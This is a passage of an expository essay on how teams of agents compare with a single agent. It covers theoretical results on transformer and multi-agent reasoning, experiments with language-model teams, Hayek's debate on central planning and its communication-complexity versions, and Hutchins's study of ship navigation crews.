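A group of agents cannot compute anything that one machine with enough time and memory cannot, because the machine can run the agents in turn. Suppose ten clerks prepare a company's accounts together and pass each other notes. One person could do the same job with ten folders, one for each clerk. She opens the first clerk's folder, does whatever he would do next, puts any note he would send into the recipient's folder, and moves on to the second clerk. After each full round, the folders look exactly as they would if all ten clerks had worked at once. If every clerk takes 100 steps, she takes 1,000, plus the time spent changing folders. The same argument applies to any finite number of people or programs that follow rules, even if some of them toss coins, since she can toss coins too.

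She does need room for all ten folders and access to all the outside information the clerks receive. The clerks' rules must also exist already, and working out good rules for agents who see different things can be much harder than following them. But if she has all this, the clerks can at most do the same work with fewer resources. Anyone who claims a task is impossible for one agent must therefore identify a limit on that agent's memory, information or time.

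In principle, a language model can act as the single clerk. Today's language models are built on a type of neural network called the transformer. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that a transformer that writes *t* tokens of reasoning can solve any problem that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, solves in *t* steps. A Turing machine can run a team of transformers, so one transformer can too. It cannot store the machine's endless tape internally, but *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that it can use the text it has written as a record of the computation. A transformer that must answer without writing out any reasoning is much weaker. Nearly all known results limit it to a class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve.

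Mathematicians build the networks in these proofs by hand, and some of these networks are unlike real models. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), for example, the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the longest computation the network has to handle, whereas a deployed model has a fixed number of layers.

### Three costs of a team

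The Turing machine argument shows that one transformer can replace a team, but not what resources it would need, since a Turing machine may need many steps to imitate one step of a transformer. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025) worked out these requirements directly in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*.

In their model, *w* agents divide an input of *N* symbols, each holding a stretch of *N*/*w*. At each time step an agent can add one token to its own reasoning or send one token to another agent or to all of them. It can receive only one token at a time. One agent acts as manager, and its last token is the team's answer. All the agents are copies of one transformer, whose number of layers stays fixed as the input grows. The transformer's attention heads retrieve information from the context, and each uses only the position with the highest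 score. Real models spread their attention over many positions, but Rizvi-Martel and colleagues argue that their lower limits on the resources needed also hold for ordinary transformers with fixed numerical precision.

The resources a team uses can be measured on a graph with a dot for each agent at each time step and an arrow for each token that an agent passes to itself or to another. Total work is the number of dots. Depth, which represents elapsed time, is the length of the longest path along the arrows. Communication is the number of dots from which a message leaves, so a broadcast to the whole team counts once. A team of *w* agents adds at most *w* dots per step, so its depth is at least its total work divided by *w*.

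### Total work is conserved

One agent can replace any team in this model with the same total work, up to a constant factor. It writes the name of a team member and then the token that member would have written, attending only to text that belongs to that member. It then finds the next member in a fixed order who has not yet finished, writes that name, and continues. It writes about two tokens for each one the team would have written, regardless of the team's size. A team therefore can't reduce total work by more than a constant factor, though it can easily increase it.

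The proof in the appendix sets no limit on the length of the single agent's context. But the model defines an agent so that everything it reads and writes must fit in its context, so the single agent's context must hold the entire input and every team member's reasoning. Suppose 32 agents split 1,024 bits evenly and each works through its share one bit at a time. Each agent needs a context of fewer than 100 tokens, while a single agent doing all the work needs about 1,000 tokens for the input and over 2,000 for the reasoning.

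If its context is shorter than that, the proposition doesn't apply, and the team may be able to do something that one agent of the same kind can't. This is a memory limit, like the ten-page notebook of the mathematician's agent. A single agent with access to files can often get around it by loading one member's text at a time, working on it, and saving it before loading the next. Reloading takes extra effort, and although the agent still has one decision loop, in practice it differs little from a team that takes turns on one computer.

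"Total work" here also includes the tokens that agents write but leaves out the arithmetic behind each token. In real transformers, the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the context length, because the model compares each token with all earlier ones. Reading 1,024 tokens in one context takes about 520,000 comparisons, while reading them in 32 separate pieces takes about 16,000. A single agent with one long context can therefore use more computation than a team with short ones, even if both write the same number of tokens.

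### Speed costs messages

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also prove that a team's speed advantage over a single agent can keep growing only if the number of messages grows too. If a team can do a task with at most five messages, for example, however long the input is and however many agents share it, then a single agent can do the same task in a fixed number of steps, so the time a team could save doesn't grow with the input.

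If each agent receives just one symbol of the input, it has only a few tokens to process and finishes in a fixed number of steps. A single transformer with some extra layers can run all these short computations at once while it reads the input. It marks the places where an agent would send a message, then writes a fixed number of tokens to work through the messages and their effects.

Two agents can nearly halve the time for some long tasks with a single message, and the proposition allows this. It rules out a team that keeps getting faster as it grows while still sending only one message.

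### Looking up, tracking and hopping

How much a team gains depends on the task. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues give bounds for three families of tasks. In the table, which leaves out constant factors, *k* is the number of hops in a chain of reasoning.

| Task | Total work | Depth | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a value | *w* | constant | constant |
| Tracking a state | *N* | *N*/*w* + log *w* | *w* |
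| Reasoning over *k* hops | *w* × *k* | *k* | *k* |

**Looking up a value** means finding, say, one person's number in a telephone directory divided among the agents. Attention can find a matching name in one step, however long the list, so a single agent with the whole directory is as fast as a team. The team's only advantage is that it can hold a larger directory. The bound on communication requires agents who find nothing to stay silent, but in the appendix's version of the protocol they each report finding nothing, so the number of messages grows with the team.

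**Tracking a state** means following a series of changes and giving the result, such as where five balls end up after a list of swaps. A team can do this much faster than one agent, because an agent that holds the middle of the list can work out the net effect of its swaps without knowing where the balls were before. Neighbouring agents then combine their results in pairs, and repeat this until one result remains, which adds only log *w* rounds for *w* agents. When every change is reversible, as swaps are, the result depends on every agent's part of the list. Each agent then has to send at least one message, and the depth must be at least proportional to *N*/*w* for a list of *N* changes.

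This can fail if the messages are too large. An agent in the middle has to describe where its stretch would lead from every possible starting state. For a system with 1,000 states and arbitrary changes, that description can take about 10,000 bits, while an agent that starts at the beginning only has to remember the current state, using about 10 bits. The bounds treat the number of states as fixed, so they don't reflect how message size grows with it.

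**Reasoning over several hops** means answering questions like "Who is the boss of the friend of George?" when the relevant facts are scattered among the agents. The manager asks every agent who George's friend is, one replies with a name, and the manager asks who that person's boss is. No agent can look up the boss until the friend is known. In the worst case, two agents hold alternate facts in the chain and have to exchange an amount of information proportional to *k*, the number of hops. Each token carries a limited amount of information, so extra agents can't reduce the depth by more than a logarithmic factor. They also add work, because every agent searches at every hop. With 32 agents and 10 hops, the team takes about 320 steps to do what one agent with all the facts could do in about 10.

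### Parity on 1,024 bits

The parity of a string of bits is whether it contains an odd or even number of ones. Computing it is the simplest case of tracking a state, since the only two states are "odd" and "even". One agent that updates its answer after each of 1,024 bits needs 1,024 steps.

If 32 agents take 32 bits each, they all finish their stretches after 32 steps. Combining 32 results in pairs takes five more rounds, for about 37 steps in sequence. The team's total work is 1,024 steps for the bits and 31 for the combinations, or 1,055, which is almost the same as the single agent's. These figures ignore the steps that agents spend sending messages, which would add a few to the depth. The same count for other team sizes gives:

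| Agents | Steps in sequence | Messages | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 0 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 513 | 1 | 1,025 |
| 32 | 37 | 31 | 1,055 |
| 256 | 12 | 255 | 1,279 |
| 1,024 | 11 | 1,023 | 2,047 |

Most of the speedup comes from the first agents added. Going from 256 to 1,024 agents saves one step but quadruples the messages. Getting the answer within 100 steps requires either a team or a single agent that works about ten times faster.

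A cleverer method than going bit by bit might help the single agent, but by no more than a constant factor. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, proved that a transformer of this kind needs a number of reasoning tokens at least proportional to the number of bits to compute parity. The result needed a proof, even though each attention head looks at only one position at a time, because the bits themselves can influence where a head looks. By the conservation of total work, a team's total work on parity must also be at least proportional to the number of bits. Otherwise, a single agent could imitate the team and use fewer tokens than the bound allows.

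Both limits are about transformers that reason in text. A single agent that can run code could count the ones with a one-line program.

Exchanging results as the agents work also matters. In majority voting over samples, several copies of a model answer the whole question independently, and the most common answer wins. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that if each voter may write only about log *N* tokens, getting parity right every time takes a nearly exponential number of voters. The team that combines results in pairs needs only *N* agents for the same depth. Voting can still help against random mistakes. The proof covers only votes that are never wrong, but Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conjecture that something similar holds for votes that are usually right.

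### The protocols on pretrained models

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested the protocols on existing language models, mainly Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. A fixed program controlled which agent sent what to whom, and prompts gave the models instructions for their parts. They compared the protocols with majority voting among eight copies that each saw the whole input. Most tests had 100 runs per setting.

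In a lookup test, the smaller model had to find a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco (eat a sandwich in Dolores Park) hidden in 10,000 to 100,000 words of essays. The team split the text among workers, and a manager picked out the answer from their reports. Averaged over all text lengths and hiding places, voting found the sentence 94% of the time and the team 99.6%. At 100,000 words the figures were 73% and 100%, so the team helped most with the longest texts. With lists of random pairs, the larger model did about equally well with voting and with a team up to 512 pairs, and the team did better on longer lists.

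The parity experiments used strings of 16 to 512 bits. Combining results in a tree was the most accurate method, and its lead grew with the length of the string. The prompts asked for one line of counting per bit, so eight voters on 512 bits should write 4,096 lines in total, while a tree of agents that each handle four bits should write about 680. The tree's lead therefore didn't come from writing more. As the theory predicts, the measured depth in tokens fell as communication rose. It rose slightly once the pieces became very small, because the models repeated the question and explained the procedure in every reply.

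The tree also did best at tracking five balls through a list of swaps, but this test gives little evidence about speed. According to the prompts, each worker started from the positions the previous worker had left, so the workers had to go one after another. The test instead measured whether models make fewer mistakes on short pieces of the list.

In the multi-hop reasoning task, the models were given 100, 200 or 500 facts about people's bosses, teachers and so on, and answered questions that took 4 to 20 hops. Asking the workers again at each hop generally beat voting, and the advantage grew with the number of hops, though voting sometimes won at four hops. Depth also rose with the number of hops, as predicted.

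These experiments support the predicted trade-offs between depth and communication, but they are weaker evidence that teams are more accurate than single agents. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tuned the size of the pieces into which they split the teams' input for the best accuracy, and didn't compare the teams with a single model given the same number of tokens to reason and check its work. They left out models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o3, because these tend to choose their own strategy and hide their reasoning. The Llama models they tested date from 2024, and newer models may need much longer inputs before splitting helps.

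### What the theory leaves out

The agents in the proofs never make mistakes, and parity is unforgiving because one wrong bit reverses the answer. In their appendix, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues calculate what happens if each call to an agent independently gives the wrong parity with probability ε. If the team makes *M* calls, the final answer is wrong with probability

(1 − (1 − 2ε)<sup>*M*</sup>) / 2.

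Suppose 32 workers handle 32 bits each and one manager combines their answers, which makes 33 calls. If each call fails 0.1% of the time, the team is wrong about 3% of the time, and if each fails 1% of the time, it is wrong about 24% of the time. Splitting the work into pairs of bits makes each call easier but takes 1,023 calls, so even at a 0.1% failure rate the team is wrong about 44% of the time. The best piece size therefore depends on how quickly a model's error rate grows with input length. Real models get worse as their contexts grow, which can favour a team even where the theory shows no gain. For example, Anchan and Sen (2026) correctly predicted in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* that splitting up a bookkeeping task would help at 20, 50 and 100 steps.

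The theory also assumes that agents advance in step, whereas real agents have to wait for the slowest. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, timed teams of one to five agents on programming jobs with 20 subtasks. They compared the results with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction *p* of a job can run in parallel, *s* workers can speed it up by at most a factor of

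1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Five workers can finish a job at most about 3.6 times as fast as one when 90% of it can run in parallel, and about 1.2 times as fast when only 20% can. With subtasks assigned in advance, the median speedup across all runs was 1.36. When the agents divided the work among themselves, it was 0.88, so they were typically slower than one agent alone. They overwrote each other's files, started subtasks before the ones they depended on were done, and spent whole rounds exchanging messages without finishing anything. Conservation of total work shows what one agent can achieve, but a team can still do unnecessary work. On the mostly sequential jobs, teams with assigned subtasks used on average 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent and finished only 1.13 times as fast.

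A further assumption is that somebody has already designed a good protocol. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of 2 to 100 agents that had to work out for themselves who should send what to whom. The teams attempted 30 tasks, such as finding the largest number in a divided list or sorting the whole list, and were compared with one agent that had the full input. Even teams of two, using the open model GPT-OSS-120B, had success rates 15 to 49% lower than the single agent's. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the best model tested, teams averaged 62% on tasks that only required collecting partial results, but 12% on tasks where any agent might need information from any other. These teams never succeeded on the second kind of task with 50 agents or more.

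All these tasks can be solved by some protocol, so the failures came from the agents, not from a limit on what teams can compute. The scoring also counted how many agents gave the right answer, which is a stricter test than in Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' model, where only the manager has to be right. Because many wrong answers were partly correct, Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents often had enough information but couldn't put it together. But the partial scores measure how close the answers were, not what information had reached each agent, so some agents may never have received what they needed.

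## Can one planner gather what many people know?

Much of the knowledge a planner would need to run an economy is in people's heads, and the economist Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no central authority could collect it. Nobody starts out knowing what everyone wants and what resources exist, though Hayek granted that if a single mind did, finding the best use of those resources would be a matter of pure logic.

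Hayek asked who should plan, not whether anyone should, since everyone who runs a shop or a farm plans. He thought the answer depended on whether it was easier to get everyone's knowledge to one authority or to give each person the extra information they need to fit their plans to everyone else's.

### What the person on the spot knows

Hayek thought that a board of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but not knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper makes a living by knowing which cargo ships are about to sail half empty. An estate agent knows about opportunities that will be gone in a week, and a foreman knows that a machine is standing idle. The shipper could easily say which ship has room, but nobody at the centre would know to ask before it sailed. Hayek doesn't call such knowledge tacit in the essay, though people often do, meaning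 that its owner can't put it into words.

Suppose an idle machine stays idle for four hours on average, and someone is equally likely to find a use for it at any moment. If it takes eight hours for a report to reach the central board and an order to come back, the chance that the machine is still idle when the order arrives is only about 14%. If it takes six minutes, the chance is 98%. Part of the difficulty Hayek described therefore came from the slow communications of 1945.

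Hayek also argued that a central authority works from statistics, which lump together things that differ in quality and location. Faster reports wouldn't remove this difficulty. The authority can't tell from a national total for steel whether any of it is the right grade and close enough for a particular factory. Hayek concluded that it would have to leave such decisions to the person on the spot.

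That person knows little about the rest of the economy, but Hayek argued that prices give them the information they need. Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin. The price of tin rises, and people who use it economise or switch to substitutes. The prices of the substitutes then rise too, and so on through the economy. Hardly any of these people need to know what happened to the tin. Hayek compared them to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials.

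A price is thus much like a relay message, and whether it is enough depends on what the recipient must decide. A strike that will end next week and a mine that has run out may raise today's tin price by the same amount. A canning company can decide how much tin to use today without knowing the cause, but a company considering building a smelter needs to know it.

### Lange's reply

Hayek's essay was part of a dispute that Ludwig von Mises had started twenty-five years earlier, when he argued that a society without prices could not maintain an extensive division of labour. Oskar Lange, a Polish economist and socialist, agreed that planners need prices but argued that they could find some of them without a market. He proposed that a central board announce prices for materials and machines, then adjust them until there were no shortages or surpluses.

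This reply is better than it may look, because the board only has to see whether there is too much or too little of each good at the current price. It can do that without learning what each person knows. But the board needs a separate price for every grade of steel in every town where the difference matters, and it has to change those prices as quickly as conditions change.

Once electronic computers existed, Lange argued more boldly that a machine could solve the economy's equations directly, and faster than a market could by trial and error. Later advocates of planning have made the same argument about faster computers. They are right about the arithmetic in the simplest case. With a million products and one linear equation for each, the textbook method takes just under 10<sup>18</sup> operations, which the fastest supercomputers can do in about a second. But the equations have up to 10<sup>12</sup>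 coefficients, one for the amount of each product that goes into making each other product. Most are zero, but somebody has to find out the rest and update them when a factory changes its methods.

One objection to central planning is that nobody could work out the best plan, even with all the data. Another is that nobody could obtain the data in the first place. An infinitely fast computer would answer only the first objection, and Hayek's essay is almost entirely about the planner's lack of data. He even called it "just conceptually possible" that one mind with all the information could reach the solution that prices bring about.

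### Is the central calculation too hard?

Real economies are not linear, so the objection about computation should be tested on a harder problem. The standard one is to find a Walrasian equilibrium, which is a price for each good such that supply equals demand when everyone buys what they most want within their budget. In the textbook story, an auctioneer finds these prices before anyone trades.

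Axtell (2005), in *The Complexity of Exchange*, compared the auctioneer's work with that of decentralised trade. Methods for finding the equilibrium can take more than polynomial time, meaning that the time grows faster than any fixed power of the economy's size. Axtell concluded that the auctioneer is an implausible picture of a market. In his alternative, agents meet in small temporary groups and make exchanges that benefit them, and many groups trade at once. An earlier version of the paper gave the number of interactions needed as proportional to the number of agents times the square of the number of goods.

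The two procedures can produce different outcomes. The auctioneer sets one price for each good, whereas in Axtell's market the price varies from deal to deal. Suppose Ruth sells a crate of apples for 10 coins in the morning, and an identical crate sells for 30 in the afternoon. By evening there may be no exchange left that anyone wants to make, but Ruth is 20 coins poorer than she would have been if the deals had come in the other order. The outcome depends on who meets whom and when, because trading shifts wealth along the way. Some groups might have done better by trading only among themselves from the start, in which case economists say that the outcome is not in the core. Axtell's procedure therefore needs less computation partly because it solves an easier problem.

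The difficulty of the auctioneer's problem also depends on what people want. When each extra unit of a good is worth as much to its owner as the last, polynomial-time methods can find the equilibrium. When people want goods in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, even deciding whether an equilibrium exists can be intractable. On the bargaining side of the comparison, Ghosal and Porter object that Axtell assumes a high level of information within each bargaining group. If the members of a group already know enough about one another to find a good exchange, Axtell has skipped a small version of Hayek's problem.

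If Axtell is right, a planner shouldn't look for the auctioneer's prices. But a planner who knew everyone's preferences could still simulate the small exchanges one after another, with about the same total work as the traders, so Axtell hasn't shown that computation requires many agents.

### How much would people have to report?

The objection about data also has a formal version. In *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, Nisan and Segal (2006) asked how much people must communicate to find the allocation with the highest total value. They studied auctions of indivisible items, such as radio spectrum licences, in which each bidder privately knows what every bundle of items is worth to them. Two licences for neighbouring regions may be worth more together than separately, so a bidder can have a different value for every bundle. With 30 items there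 are 2<sup>30</sup> possible bundles, counting the empty one, so a full report from one bidder would contain over a billion numbers.

Nisan and Segal proved that if nothing is known about the bidders' values in advance, even two bidders must communicate at least as much as one full report in the worst case. A case with two items shows why. Ann and Ben value a lamp and a rug as follows:

| Allocation | Ann's value | Ben's value | Total |
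|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets both | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Ann gets the lamp, Ben the rug | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Ann gets the rug, Ben the lamp | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Ben gets both | 0 | 50 | 50 |

All four allocations tie. If the rug alone were worth 21 to Ann, the best choice would be to give her the rug and Ben the lamp. If it were worth 19, that allocation would be worse than the other three, which would still tie. Changing any of her other values would also change which allocations are best, so a procedure that ignores any of them will sometimes choose badly.

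The general argument takes any set of values *v* for Ann and gives Ben the matching values: each bundle is worth to him what everything is worth to Ann, minus what the remaining items are worth to her. All allocations then tie, as in the table. Now suppose that a different set of values for Ann, *w*, with its own matching Ben, led to exactly the same messages and so to the same allocation, in which Ann gets bundle *S*. Each person's messages depend only on their own values and on what they have heard. If the Ann with values *v* met the Ben who matches *w*, the messages and the allocation would therefore be the same again, and the total value would be

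*w*(everything) + *v*(*S*) − *w*(*S*).

This is the best possible total only if *S* is the bundle for which *v* exceeds *w* by the most. Pairing the other Ann with the other Ben shows that *S* must also be the bundle for which *v* exceeds *w* by the least. Both can be true only if the difference is the same for every bundle. The empty bundle is worth nothing to either Ann, so the difference is zero, and *v* and *w* must be identical. Each possible set of values therefore needs its own messages.

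A more intelligent planner still faces this bound if the allocation has to be provably right. Nisan and Segal imagine an all-knowing oracle who only has to prove to an outsider that its allocation is the best one. The oracle would still have to announce prices at which each bidder prefers their own share to any other, which in general requires a separate price for each bundle and each bidder.

The result supports Hayek in that any procedure that finds the best allocation must reveal supporting prices, even if its designer doesn't think of it as a market. But it also undermines his claim that prices are economical, because a price for every bundle is not a short summary. That claim is a theorem only for certain economies, mainly ones where people can divide goods finely and prefer mixtures to extremes. For these economies, Nisan and Segal credit earlier economists with proving that using one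 price per good takes the least communication of any procedure that meets a continuity condition. In the general case, the bound applies equally to a market and a planner, so it can't show that one succeeds where the other fails.

A planner that settles for less than the best allocation may still need too much information. With two bidders, selling everything as one lot to the higher bidder guarantees at least half the maximum value. Guaranteeing more than half for 40 items requires communicating at least 138 billion bits, which Nisan and Segal calculated would take 164 years to type. A computer can now send that much in a few minutes, but each extra item roughly doubles the number of bits, and 60 items would need about 15 million gigabytes.

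Many real cases are easier. If the items are substitutes, so that raising the price of one never lowers demand for another, 30 prices are enough for 30 items, and the bidders can find them with moderate communication. If an extra item is worth less to a bidder the more they already have, finding the exact optimum still takes exponential communication. But an auctioneer who gives each item in turn to whoever gains most from it is sure to achieve at least half the maximum total value. With ten bidders and 30 items, the bidders need to report only 300 numbers.

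The theorem also assumes that bidders report honestly and that money can change hands. Nisan and Segal found some patterns of values for which even the average amount of communication is exponential, but they don't claim these are realistic. No human bidder has a separate value for each of a billion bundles, so the worst case probably overstates what a real planner would have to collect.

Nisan and Segal believed that communication was a worse bottleneck than computation in practice. Finding the best allocation is intractable in theory, but programs of the time could do it for hundreds of items once the bids were in. Simulated auctions in which the auctioneer still had to draw out the bidders' preferences had handled at most about a dozen items.

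### Planning for agents who can't talk

Hayek wanted to leave decisions to people on the spot, but their decisions still have to fit together. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) asked how hard it is to plan in advance for a team of such people. In their model, two or more agents share one goal, and at each step each agent makes its own observation and chooses its own action. The planner has to give each agent a rule for choosing actions based on everything that agent has observed so far, and must determine whether some set of rules reaches a given average reward.

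For one agent that sees only part of the situation, this problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in the class PSPACE. A computer can solve any problem in this class using an amount of memory that is at most some fixed power of the length of the problem's description, though it may take a very long time. The computer can work through a huge number of cases in limited memory by erasing its work on each case before starting the next. This works for a single agent because the best action after one series of observations doesn't depend on what the agent would have done after a different series.

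For two agents who can't share their observations, the problem is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, which may double with each symbol added to the problem's description. The solution may be exponentially long, and finding it may take longer than checking it. Wiping the whiteboard no longer works, because Ann's best action depends on what Ben will do, and Ben's action depends on observations that Ann hasn't seen. The planner has to jointly choose Ann's response to each thing she might see and Ben's response to each thing he might see.

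The proof uses a game that resembles questioning two suspects in separate rooms. The game has a few types of tile, rules about which types may lie side by side, and a grid with about a million squares on each side. A referee privately tells each agent the position of one square and asks which tile lies there. If the two squares are the same or adjacent, the answers must fit together. Neither agent knows the other's square, so the only safe plan is to agree beforehand on a legal tiling of the whole grid, which has about a trillion squares. The problem's description is tiny by comparison, because 20 binary digits are enough to give the length of a side. If the agents could talk after hearing their squares, they would need only two tiles that fit together.

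Mathematicians have proved that no polynomial-time method solves every case of the two-agent problem. Most expect the same is true of the one-agent problem, but no one has proved it. Nearly all also believe that NEXP is larger than PSPACE, which is unproved too. Bernstein and colleagues assume that there are fewer steps than possible states, and their result concerns finding the best plan in the worst case. Finding a nearly best plan is just as hard in general.

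Free and instant communication removes the extra difficulty. Suppose one central agent receives every observation as soon as someone makes it and directs every action. She can do at least as well as the best team, because she can apply each member's rule to that member's observations. She can also use what one member sees to decide what another should do, which the team can't do without communicating. If the members can freely and instantly tell each other everything, they can do as well as she can, and their problem becomes a single-agent one. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) showed that free communication reduces the team's planning problem from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete. Roth (2007) used the same fact to turn team problems into more tractable single-agent ones.

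Pynadath and Tambe assume that messages arrive instantly and without errors, and that all the members want the same thing. None of these assumptions holds in Hayek's economy, where messages take time and people have different goals. But letting people decide locally, as Hayek proposed, doesn't make the joint problem easier, and no market solves it exactly. Hayek accepted something like this when he wrote that price adjustments are probably never perfect, and that what matters is that people move in the right direction. This standard is closer to Simon's satisficing than to an optimal plan.

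### Societies as computers, and planners with AI

Computer scientists have mostly applied these tools to auctions and robots. *Computational foundations of the human world* (Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying them to whole societies, which it describes as distributed computing systems. Axtell and others had already described markets this way, as *An AI Theory of Mind Can Enhance Our Collective Intelligence* (Harré, Drysdale and Ruiz-Serra, 2025) points out. Hamilton and colleagues mostly add a list of questions, such as how the effort of coordination grows with population. They have no new theorem or measurement that would settle Hayek's dispute.

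They do distinguish between where information is held and where it is processed, which people in the dispute often don't. Information about what people want is almost always spread across the population, but it can still be processed centrally. In an election, for example, voters hold the preferences and a commission counts them. In an idealised free market, the processing is as spread out as the information. An army is in between, with reports passing up through several levels and orders passing down.

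Central processing of dispersed knowledge is thus quite ordinary, and it works best when each person can briefly report what matters. A voter conveys only a few bits of information on a ballot, but a factory manager might need a book to describe everything the factory could do differently. Hamilton and colleagues cite a long tradition in economics of arguing that markets reach efficient allocations that no central mechanism could feasibly compute. Nisan and Segal's bound gives reason to doubt that this is generally true, because it limits markets as well.

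The case that AI revives central planning is strongest against Hayek's objection that statistics leave out local facts. A language model can read repair logs, emails and delivery notes, so a planner who uses one doesn't have to reduce local facts to national totals. Cheap sensors and fast networks shorten the delay that made the report of an idle machine useless. A planner with a model that predicts what people usually want could also ask only about the exceptions. In Nisan and Segal's terms, the planner would know in advance that people's valuations belong to a restricted class, which is how the easy cases in their paper avoid exponential communication.

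Some of the data would be missing however good the model was. Hayek remarked that a manager has to work constantly to keep costs down, and part of that work is trying things whose results nobody knows yet. There are no data from an experiment that nobody has run, so the planner would have to order it or leave the manager free to try it.

People also have reasons to misreport. A manager who expects the planner to base next year's quota on this year's report will be tempted to understate what the factory can do. Nisan and Segal describe a scheme that removes the temptation by paying each person the sum of everyone else's gains, so that everyone wants the total gain to be as high as possible. With *n* people, the planner pays out *n* − 1 times the total gain, though it can recover some of this through participation fees. A more intelligent planner might catch more lies but would still need some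 such arrangement to make honesty worthwhile.

AI also changes the economy the planner has to understand. If every firm uses models to find new products and suppliers, the planner has more to predict, including the behavior of systems as capable as its own. This is the earlier problem of an agent smaller than its environment, but here the environment grows as the agent does.

An AI planner for a whole economy might have Hayek's problem internally. If the reports don't all fit into one context, the planner has to divide them among several contexts and work from summaries, which may leave out local details that the plan turns out to need.

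## How do crews and instruments do what no member does alone?

A navigation crew finds its ship's position by splitting a calculation into small, easy tasks and passing on each result in a form the next person can use immediately. In *Cognition in the Wild*, the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins (1995) studied such crews on US Navy ships and treated each crew, together with its charts and instruments, as a single system that computes. This is the central idea of distributed cognition, the view that people, tools and procedures do some cognitive work together.

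### Fixing a ship's position

For most of a voyage, one person does the navigation alone. Near land there is less room for mistakes, and the crew needs a new position about every three minutes. On the helicopter transport that Hutchins calls the *Palau*, a team of up to ten people did this work as the ship passed through San Diego harbour. Charles Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describes the cycle:

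1. A crew member announces over the intercom that it is time to take bearings, which are the compass directions of landmarks.
2. Two observers, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks between them through a device that shows a compass scale. They report each bearing over the intercom.
3. A recorder on the bridge writes the bearings in a log and repeats them aloud.
4. The plotter sets each bearing on a hoey, a protractor with a movable arm, and draws a line at that angle through the landmark on the chart.
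5. The three lines form a small triangle, and the plotter takes the ship to be inside it.

Meanwhile, someone else measures the depth of the water. The navigator and an assistant supervise the team and give orders to the helmsman. Nobody follows the whole process at once. The observers see the landmarks but not the chart, and the plotter works from numbers others have read.

The chart and the hoey save the plotter a good deal of trigonometry. Suppose a tower stands 3 miles due east of a lighthouse. From the ship, the lighthouse lies 38° west of north and the tower 41° east of north. The ship's distance south of the line between them is

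3 / (tan 38° + tan 41°) ≈ 1.82 miles,

and it is 1.82 × tan 38° ≈ 1.42 miles east of the lighthouse. The plotter gets the same answer by drawing two lines and looking at where they cross. According to a technical description of the tool, *Hoey Position Plotter*, its markings also remove any need for mental arithmetic when setting the angle. Surveyors and toolmakers did much of the work long before the ship sailed.

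A navigator working alone gets the same help from the chart. The team is there because one person can't work on both sides of the ship and at the chart table within three minutes. This limit of time and place depends on the equipment, and a satellite receiver that plots the position automatically would remove it.

### How the crew catches errors

Two bearings give a position but no way to check it. Two lines cross somewhere unless they are parallel, so a wrong bearing produces a wrong position that looks as good as a right one. A third line makes the error visible because the three lines form a triangle, which grows with the error. If the landmark is two nautical miles away, an error of one degree shifts its line by about 65 metres at the ship, and an error of ten degrees shifts it by about 640. The plotter can see the error without calculating anything, although the triangle alone doesn't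 show which bearing is wrong.

In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins observed teams on several ships and found surprisingly high error rates. But the teams caught virtually all the errors themselves, so someone who saw only their final output would not have suspected how many there were.

Crews catch errors partly because people in different jobs think about the same number differently. An observer can treat a bearing as three digits to read out, but the plotter has to treat it as a direction, so the plotter is more likely to notice when it makes no sense. Sailors' careers also help, because novices start by taking bearings and later move on to processing them, so whoever receives a wrong figure has usually done the job that produced it. Team members also overhear one another and correct mistakes that aren't their responsibility. This works less well under a heavy workload, when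 people make more mistakes and have less attention to spare for other people's.

Seifert and Hutchins describe a novice who was asked at noon how far west the ship could go and still be back in harbour by four o'clock. The ship was already west of the harbour. He measured four hours' travel from the harbour and marked the spot on the chart. A more experienced sailor saw the mark and pointed out that the ship could not sail that far and be back by four. If the ship had been one hour out, for example, it could have gone west for another hour and a half. Because the novice worked on the chart and not in his head, the other sailor could see which part of the method he had understood.

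These observations are good evidence of how a team catches errors, but they do not show that a team ends up with fewer errors than one person would. Seifert and Hutchins give no error counts and did not compare the teams with a single navigator who had the same instruments and enough time.

A crew can also reorganise itself without anyone planning the new arrangement. *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes a ship that lost an important piece of navigational equipment while entering harbour. The team tried ways of sharing the extra work, rather chaotically at first, and soon settled into a new routine. Hutchins argues that crediting such a change to conscious design can be misleading.

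### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

Hutchins also flew as an observer on more than 100 airline flights. Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* explains how the crew of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80 handles the speeds it needs for landing. An airliner's wings are shaped for fast flight and don't produce enough lift at low speeds, so as the plane slows down, the pilots extend slats and flaps, panels that enlarge the wing. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, below which the wing may stall and lose its lift. The pilots can't extend everything early, because fast-moving air strains the panels. The right speeds also depend on the plane's weight.

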